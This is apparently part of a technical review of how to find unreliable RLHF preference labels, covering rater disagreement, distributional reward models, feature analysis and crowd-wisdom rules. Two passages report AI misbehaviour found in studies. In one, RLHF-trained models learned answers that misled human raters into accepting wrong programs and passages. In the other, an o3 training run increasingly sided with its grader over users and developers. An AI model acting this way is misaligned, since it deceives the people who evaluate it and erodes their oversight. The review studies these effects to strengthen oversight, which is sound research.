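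They did not train a model with the penalty, though they cite an experiment in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The correction requires knowing which beliefs are false, and therefore already knowing where the labels are wrong in that domain. It also needs an automatic detector of agreement, and training may produce answers that agree in ways the detector misses.

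Even with a perfect detector, applying the same penalty to every wrong answer changes how common wrong answers are but not the proportions of different kinds among them. If a developer did this in the second example, wrong answers would stay at 20%, but at β = 4 about 99% of them would still be the kind that raters find convincing.

### The same raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over.

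There were two tasks:

- **Long passages.** The model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.
- **Programs.** The model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own. The reference was a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

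Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters earned more for correct judgements, never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an answer came from the starting model or the trained one.

For the passages, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model, based on earlier judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63).

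| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. The last row of the table covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain that row's result.

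After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse on passages than a coin toss would. On programs, their accuracy fell from about 69% to 54%. A developer who had measured accuracy on the starting model's programs would have recorded about 69%. These figures come from verdicts on single answers, not preference labels, but a rater who accepts a wrong program as correct has little reason to rank it below a working one.

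Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the decline. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. The evidence for programs is weaker than for passages because it comes from only ten raters. Nine of them became less accurate, and the average increase in error was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each passage result).

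For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. On 160 of the original questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than it had with the other rewards. So more training does not by itself make a model's errors much harder to catch, and the choice of reward probably accounts for most of the difference.

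The raters had three minutes to read 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits or more skilled raters, either of which might have reduced the effect. But such short times are not unusual. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers typically spent less than three minutes looking for errors in a pair of answers.

### A dispute over the passage results

A later check of the code casts doubt on the passage results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages, so they had no way to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

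Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. They also gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer language model and its reasoning, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward, so it is unknown whether raters would still have become worse at judging the answers.

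Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model some domains, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

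The passage results are therefore best read as an extreme case, in which the reward contains almost no information about the truth. They provide little evidence about how much ordinary RLHF harms raters' judgement. The repeat with full passages is encouraging because, with the source available, a reward model trained on ordinary preference votes helped the model find correct answers.

The result for programs is more robust. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues say they would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

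### Repeating the map during training

A map made from the starting model's answers can understate the problem. During training, errors can become more common even if raters judge them as well as before, as in the example where their share grew from 20% to 65%. Raters can also become worse at catching errors, as they did with programs.

The model's response to its reward can also change during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that later in an o3 training run without safety training, the model more often sided with what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers. That grader was an automatic scorer, not a group of raters. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in another model,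 Olmo 3.

Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models at several points in training, and a developer could audit the map the same way. The developer would keep a fixed set of prompts for each domain and sample new answers from the current model at each point. Experts would check the answers, and the original rater pool would label pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The developer needs both the share of wrong answers and the label accuracy, because in the example with convincing errors, the share of wrong answers fell at first while label accuracy was already falling. If experts check 200 answers per domain, a share near 20% is accurate to within about 6 points, which is enough to detect a rise to 41% but not one to 23%.

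Once the reward model exists, best-of-N selection offers a preview of optimisation. In the same example, 100 ordinary answers would contain about one convincing error. But the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 100 for the same prompt would have a 63% chance of being a convincing error. Experts who check only the selected answers would therefore find the problem quickly. The preview will still miss errors that the starting model makes only once in many thousands of answers, and strong optimisation can make some of those common too.

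## Finding unreliable domains from the labels alone

Expert checks are slow and expensive, so a developer needs to decide which domains to check first. Some signs of unreliability appear in the labels themselves. Raters may disagree with each other, or a rater may change their mind when the same comparison comes up again. The labels may also follow some feature of the answers, such as their format. Researchers have built methods around each of these signs. Because none of the methods needs a reference answer, they are inexpensive but can't show directly that a label is wrong.

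### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* measures disagreement in MultiPref, where four raters compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It counts a comparison as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

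The researchers then read samples of contested comparisons, about 150 from each dataset, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
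| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. The study concludes that individual taste or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements.

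For a developer looking for wrong labels, the last row matters most. If these samples are typical, only one in seven contested comparisons in MultiPref involves an error, and one in four in HelpSteer2. In some of those, neither answer is correct. For example, one prompt asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer proposed Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other proposed the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator by itself.

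Ranking domains by how often raters disagree would penalise domains where people simply have different tastes. A developer can reduce this problem by counting disagreement only on factual prompts and pairing answers of similar length and format. The ranking would still miss shared errors, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other.

### How reward models treat contested comparisons

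A developer might hope that the reward model would at least be less certain about contested comparisons. To test this, the researchers trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choices. They then calculated the probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher:

| Raters' labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 75% |
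| Contested | 80% | 72% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 73% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 67% |

The reward models were about as certain when raters were split as when they agreed. If a reward model predicts an 80% chance that one answer is preferred to another, it scores that answer 1.4 higher, however the raters voted. Optimisation responds only to this gap, so it pushes a language model about as hard towards an answer that divides raters as towards one they all like.

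Training on majority labels explains part of this, because a three-to-one vote gets the same label as a unanimous one. But training on every individual label in MultiPref lowered the figures to 66% for contested comparisons and 67% for uncontested ones, so the models still did not distinguish between the two.

The study also used AUROC to measure how well small score gaps identify contested comparisons. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these models' score gaps gave 0.44 to 0.49. AI judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 74% of contested comparisons and 73% of uncontested ones.

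### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed a reward model that estimates how much people's judgements of an answer vary. The paper starts from the idea of hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or what instructions they followed.

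In their illustration, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total, and that mentioning the grant lowers the satisfaction of each by 1 point but raises that of every other user by 10. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But a label records only which answer a user prefers, not by how much, so 80% of the labels favor leaving the grant out.

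Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with two numbers: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean is how good people find the answer on average, and the standard deviation is how widely their judgements spread. The probability of a preference follows from both:

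P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives a 92% chance that a rater prefers A. If both standard deviations are 2, the chance falls to 64%. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the formula matches the labels as closely as possible. A developer can then look for answers with a large standard deviation.

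σ can't be estimated from comparisons of a single pair of answers. A 64% preference could mean a 1-point gap with standard deviations of 2, or a 0.25-point gap with standard deviations of 0.5. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons with other answers. Suppose an excellent answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 would beat it 17% of the time, because some people love that answer. If people agreed more closely that the weaker answer was mediocre, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would win only 0.2% of the time. In real datasets, most answers appear in very few comparisons, so the model has to infer σ from answers with similar text.

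The researchers first tested the method on artificial data, where each option was a number from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their own number. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the people valued them at twice their number and half at zero. The method correctly assigned a high variance to the options above 0.8. Standard training scored those options too low, as the Borda result predicts. An option at 0.9 is worth more on average than one at 0.7, but it wins only 50% of comparisons with random options, while the one at 0.7 wins 80%.

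They then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. For one half of it, raters chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The reward model was not told which instruction applied. To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the researchers used

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

A value near 1 means that the text of the answers explains nearly all the variation in how people value them. The main version of the method gave 0.89 for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined value showed that the method had detected the mix of two goals in the data. Penalising answers with widely spread scores also made the reward model less likely to favour unsafe answers to manipulative prompts.

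A developer could calculate r² for each domain, but no fixed value separates reliable domains from unreliable ones. A second version of the method, which estimates the probability of each of several score levels instead of a mean and variance, gave 0.41 for the combined data and 0.53 for the harmless half alone. Since 0.53 indicates mixed goals in the first version and a single goal in the second, r² values are only comparable within one version. Like the intraclass correlation, r² also falls when the answers in a domain are similar in quality.

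The method works less well on individual comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* measured its AUROC on real contested labels as 0.55 for MultiPref and 0.57 for HelpSteer2. The method also predicted raters' choices worse than standard reward models did. The study's own variant, which also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer, reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another variant predicts how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and flags answers likely to receive both extremes. It reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, the only dataset with the scores it needs.

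An AUROC of 0.62 is still low. If the scores for contested and uncontested comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the contested comparisons also flags about a third of the uncontested ones. Averaging scores over a domain helps. If half the comparisons in one domain are contested and a fifth in another, a sample of about 500 from each would usually be enough to distinguish the difference in average scores from chance, provided the model works equally well in both domains.

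Once trained, such a model can also scan prompts that nobody has labelled. The researchers used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test set drawn from real users, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some answers complied with the request and others refused. Eight of the 50 prompts were underspecified. The researchers did not read a random sample for comparison, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

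When every rater holds the same false belief, this kind of model learns a high mean and a small standard deviation for the false answer, just as it would for a true answer that everyone recognised.

### Repeated and reworded items

High variance can come from raters who disagree with each other or from raters who have no settled view. Asking the same person twice helps to tell these apart. Ghafouri and colleagues found the rater who scored a routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100, and they looked for more such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In 683 cases, the same person had rated two near-identical items, and in 20% of those cases the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

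The typical PRISM rater was reportedly inconsistent on more than half of similar prompts, but that figure is probably misleading. PRISM raters scored several models' answers to each prompt, so many pairs with the same prompt seem to contain different answers, which may deserve different scores.

The researchers took the 44 inconsistent cases in which both the prompt and the answer were exactly the same, and judged what each one revealed:

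- In 25 cases, they found no real opinion behind the scores. The greeting is an example, since it gives a rater almost nothing to evaluate.
- In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.
- In four, the rater had apparently misread the task. One gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
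- In the last case, the rater appeared to have a real but unsettled opinion.

These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that over half of all labels are empty. The categories are also the researchers' interpretations, since the researchers could not ask the raters.

Rewording a question tests whether people are judging its substance or its phrasing. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, raters as a group scored the first version 15 points higher, so they may have seen a difference in substance that the researchers did not. Because there were only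 three pairs, one questionable match could change the 17% figure a lot.

The finding that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts uses a different measure, which needs no repeats. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of that rater's scores

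A value well below 1 suggests that the rater treats the theme consistently. A value near 1 means that the scores vary as much as if the theme made no difference. Because the measure is calculated by theme, a developer could easily adapt it to domains. But it has two weaknesses. First, a careful rater who gives 5 to a mild privacy question and 95 to a request for help with stalking looks inconsistent. Second, scores near the top of the scale can't vary much. If they average 90, their variance can't exceed 900, compared with 2,500 if they average 50. Raters who consider a theme very harmful therefore tend to look consistent, which may explain part of the 13-point gap between more and less consistent raters, and some of the changed verdicts.

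Exact repeats are easier to interpret for preference labels. Suppose a rater either has a stable preference about a comparison or tosses a coin each time. A second toss differs from the first half the time, so if 20% of labels change on repetition, about 40% were coin tosses. Repeating 400 comparisons from a domain would give that estimate a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

A low rate of change is harder to interpret, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will be consistent, and so will one who wrongly believes that the Earth is nearer the Sun in the northern summer. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that raters who understand "helpful" differently can each apply their own meaning consistently.

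### What disagreement can reveal in principle

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out mathematically which explanations of disagreement a developer can tell apart. They describe the raters' views of a comparison with three quantities:

- μ is the average direction of preference, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A. (This is not the μ of distributional preference learning.)
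- τ is persistent disagreement, or how much raters differ from each other in ways that last.
- α is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

Most datasets force a choice and don't record who made it. Such labels reveal μ and nothing else. The table shows what further data would add in five imaginary groups of raters:

| What the raters do | Choose A | Two raters disagree | Same rater changes on repetition | "No preference", if allowed |
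|---|---|---|---|---|
| All know that A is true | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All wrongly believe that A is true | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All choose on a passing impulse | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| None has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last three groups produce the same forced-choice labels. Repeated questions to the same rater pick out the group with two lasting camps, because

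disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ / 2

A "no preference" option separates the other two groups, so a developer needs both additions to identify all three quantities. The first two groups remain identical in every column, even though one is always right and the other is always wrong.

The tests used only artificial data, with 512 ordinary labels for each comparison and up to 64 repeats. Real datasets rarely have more than five labels per comparison. But because the formula is a simple difference, a developer can average it over a whole domain. With 400 pairs of labels from different raters and 400 repeats, the average τ would have a margin of error of about 0.14.

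Suppose two raters disagree on 40% of comparisons about employment law. If raters change their own labels 35% of the time when they see the same comparison again, τ is only 0.1 and most of the disagreement is noise, and collecting more labels per comparison may reduce it. If they change 15% of the time, τ is 0.5, and the developer should find out what divides the raters, for example by comparing groups with different backgrounds or training. The formula assumes raters judge each comparison afresh. If they remember their first answer, they will repeat it and τ will look too large, so the developer should wait some weeks before repeating a comparison.

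Raters can also share an error without sharing a false belief. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may change which answers raters prefer. If everyone works under the same conditions, their labels could shift in the same direction, and checks based on agreement would miss the shift. This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no data from raters. A developer could test it by having raters judge the same comparison again in a different shift or after a break. If the conditions never vary, their effect can't be detected from the labels.

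### Disagreement depends on the question format

How a developer asks for a judgement also affects where raters disagree. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and notes that these can interact. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested the role of the task by changing it while keeping the data and raters the same.

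The researchers recruited 33 graduate students to judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, with two students per comparison. The same students scored the answers separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them as a pair. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least 3 points apart on a five-point scale. This happened for about 10% of items when students scored the answers separately and 13% when they chose between them.

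Few items were ambiguous in both formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and chance would give roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The size of the disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. The students picked the same winner in both formats just 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing between a pair (59%).

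Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task's design than on the item. Their experiment can't fully support this, because nobody repeated the same format. With two raters per item, a lapse of attention can make an item ambiguous one week and clear the next, so the overlap might have been low even if the format had stayed the same. Still, a domain with little disagreement about scores may not have little disagreement about preferences, so the map should record which format the raters used.

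The study also found that small language models are a poor substitute for a second rater here. The items on which pairs of models disagreed barely overlapped with those on which students disagreed (overlap below 0.07).

### Finding the features that raters reward

A cue that all raters follow causes no disagreement, but it does affect which answers win. Earlier work measured features that researchers had chosen in advance, such as length or citations. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features automatically:

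1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features, here 32, using only about four of them per pair on average. The limit encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable contrast.
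3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it what distinguishes the answers. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the feature is kept only if the results match its values better than chance.
4. Estimate how much each feature affects the labels, allowing for length.

The last step uses a regression like the one that measured the effect of citations on votes:

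log-odds that A wins = a + βz + γ × (difference in length)

Here z is the value of the feature, positive if answer A has more of it and negative if B does, and β is again the feature's effect.

The first three steps don't need labels, so a developer can check whether the answers differ in useful ways before paying anyone to compare them. For instance, if the two answers to each medical prompt are equally assertive, the labels can't show whether raters reward an assertive tone.

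Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, five of them in detail. These are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
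| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Raters in different datasets often rewarded opposite things. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and the preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

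The descriptions need careful reading. In the examples behind the sustainability result, the topic was irrelevant to the request. One user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. The result probably doesn't reflect hostility to environmentalism, since three quarters of the raters in that dataset described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it matters.

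Two checks suggest that the features reflect real reasons for raters' choices. In Community Alignment, some raters explained their choices in writing. An AI judge found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in the response pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The features also achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting labels. That share ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so in some datasets the features leave most of what drives the labels unexplained.

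The method can also reveal differences between individual raters if the dataset records who gave each label. In Community Alignment, raters differed most over whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. They generally preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

### Correcting labels with a feature

Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a harmful request, the other complied, and users chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The model chose the safe answer 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the feature, the figure rose to 46.2%. Performance on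 other skills, including mathematics, did not change significantly.

This shows that a developer can use a feature to find a small group of influential labels and change their effect before training a language model. But the method did not show that the labels were wrong. The researchers decided that a safe refusal should win, whatever users preferred. To make the equivalent decision in a factual domain, a developer would need to know which answers are true.

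### Running the method by domain

The researchers analysed whole datasets, but the method could also compare domains. A developer would train the autoencoder once on all the data, so that each feature means the same thing in every domain, and then fit the regression separately for each domain. Suppose a definitive tone raises an answer's win rate by 3 points in cooking and 15 points in tax law. Experts could then check a sample of the tax pairs to see whether raters are responding to the tone of the answers or to their accuracy.

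This takes a lot of data. Estimating a feature's effect to within 10 points requires about 400 pairs that differ on that feature. If a tenth of pairs do, the developer needs about 4,000 labels per domain. Testing 32 features in 20 domains means 640 tests, and about 32 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the developer should confirm promising results on new labels.

A more basic limit is that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is partly why Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Two answers that recommend 5 ml and 50 ml of a medicine in otherwise identical words would probably have almost the same embedding, so no feature would reflect the difference, even if every rater chose the wrong dose.

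A false claim that appears in many answers might be easier to find. In a set of labels about food, for example, the method might show that answers with the feature "warns that genetically modified food is unsafe" win more often. Someone who knew the science would recognise this as a likely error shared by the raters, even though the raters had never disagreed. They would need that knowledge because the labels would look the same if the claim were true. Nobody has tested whether the method finds such features.

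## Finding errors that most raters share

A developer needs information from outside the labels to expose a mistake that nearly all raters make. This information can come from asking the raters a further question, having AI models check the labels, or having experts check a sample.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the percentage of other people they expect to give each answer. Their rule selects the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

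Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think so because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of raters say yes, and on average they predict that 75% will say yes. A majority vote gives the wrong answer. But "yes" is 10 points less popular than predicted and "no" is 10 points more popular (35% against 25%), so the rule correctly selects "no".

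To see why predictions would run too high, imagine a second world in which Philadelphia really is the capital. Nobody there has learned about Harrisburg, so more people say yes, perhaps 86%. Raters know both percentages but not which world they live in, and they start by thinking the two equally likely. A rater's own belief is then a clue:

- A rater who believes "yes" gives the second world a probability of 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.65) = 57%, and predicts 0.57 × 86 + 0.43 × 65 = 77% yes votes.
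- A rater who believes "no" gives it a probability of 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.35) = 29%, and predicts 0.29 × 86 + 0.71 × 65 = 71%.

The average prediction is 0.65 × 77 + 0.35 × 71, or about 75%. Every prediction falls between 65% and 86%, so the average must be above the real figure of 65%. The exact percentages don't matter, as long as an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false.

In the study, people who said yes generally expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The two groups were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident votes would not have corrected the majority answer.

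Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule selects the answer best supported by the raters' evidence, but only under strong assumptions. There must be very many raters, and their judgements must be independent once the true answer is fixed. Raters must also know how votes would split if each answer were true, and reason correctly from their own belief. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. The economist Aurelien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if raters have no idea what others think and predict a 50-50 split, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

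### How well the rule works with people

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for 80 general-knowledge questions. Crowd workers answered only the general-knowledge questions, and they mostly predicted splits between 40% and 60%, which gave the rule little information.

The questions also gave the rule unusually many majority errors to correct. Each question about capitals named the state's largest city, which in most states is not the capital. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority in pilot studies had been wrong on about half. If the majority was again wrong on about 39 of the 80, a 14% reduction in errors means that the rule corrected five or six of them. In an ordinary dataset, where the majority is usually right, the rule would have fewer errors to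 correct and could overturn more correct verdicts.

Later tests with forecasts suggest that the rule depends on who the raters are. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict American football games, basketball games and elections:

| Forecasts | People included | Majority correct | Rule correct |
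|---|---|---|---|
| Football | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football | Top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections | All crowd workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections | Perfect score on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections | Called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball | Mostly members of online sports forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Most of these differences involve only a few games or races, so no single row is strong evidence. The pattern still suggests choosing raters by testing their knowledge rather than by asking them to describe it.

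The rule fails when none of the raters has any evidence. Suppose raters compare two answers about the deadline for suing over a broken contract, and nobody knows the law. If 70% choose the more confident answer whether or not it is right, the vote contains no information about the truth. If raters correctly predict that 70%, the outcome is random. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the error in their predictions. The rule always picks the confident answer if they predict 60%, and always picks the other answer if they predict 80%.

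Applying the rule to preference labels raises two more problems. First, raters may choose an answer for its style, so a developer should ask them which answer is more accurate, not which is better. Second, the rule needs many raters. In the Philadelphia example, with the average prediction held at 75%, the rule would give the right verdict only 57% of the time with five raters, compared with 24% for majority vote. Reaching 95% takes about 60 raters. Few preference datasets have anywhere near that many per comparison, so the rule is practical only for a small sample.

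### Tests of the rule on preference data

Nobody seems to have tested the rule on people's preference labels. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) comes closest for human raters, extending the rule from single answers to rankings. Each participant predicts only the group's top choice or a single ranking, because predicting how often others will give every possible ranking would be impractical. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and nine have 362,880. This method could suit projects like InstructGPT, whose contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time.

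Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested a version of the rule with AI models as the raters. They used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose labels come from an AI model. They calculated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how often the models agreed across the dataset, instead of asking the models for them. In 15 of 16 groups of four models, the rule matched the dataset's labels more often than majority voting did, by up to about 3 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it did worse than majority voting in all 16 groups.

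The UltraFeedback experiment doesn't test whether the rule can correct a wrong majority, because this version of the rule can't overturn a three-to-one majority between two answers. Its formula in effect weights each model's vote by how often that model disagrees with the others. When one model opposes three, each of its past disagreements with them adds as much weight to their side as to its own, so its vote can't outweigh theirs. Unless the models favour the answer shown first or second, the gain therefore comes from breaking two-to-two ties better than a coin toss.

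Other results with AI raters are negative. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four language models judge 871 code-review items and found the rule about one point less accurate than majority voting. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five models to predict each other's answers. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the rule's answer was wrong 80% of the time. The test's creators had kept only questions that leading models failed, so a wrong majority was likely. The rule should help in that situation, but it failed because few models both answered correctly and predicted that the others would be wrong.

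### Using AI models to flag wrong labels

Researchers can also compare labels with AI models' verdicts. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for four factual consistency datasets, whose labels record whether a source passage supports a text. They gave 160 examples from each dataset to four models, including GPT-4, with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the models' probabilities to get one verdict and a confidence level for each example. Where the verdict contradicted the label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the verdict.

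One passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled as unsupported by the passage. The models were 98% confident that the passage did support it, and the researchers agreed.

| Dataset | Models contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Share of contradictions in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
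| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact verification) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Overall, when the models contradicted a label, the label was wrong slightly under half the time, so a developer shouldn't replace every contradicted label with the models' verdict. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong. Reversing only the training labels that the models contradicted with high confidence improved a model trained on the data by up to 4%, while reversing the same number of labels at random did not help.

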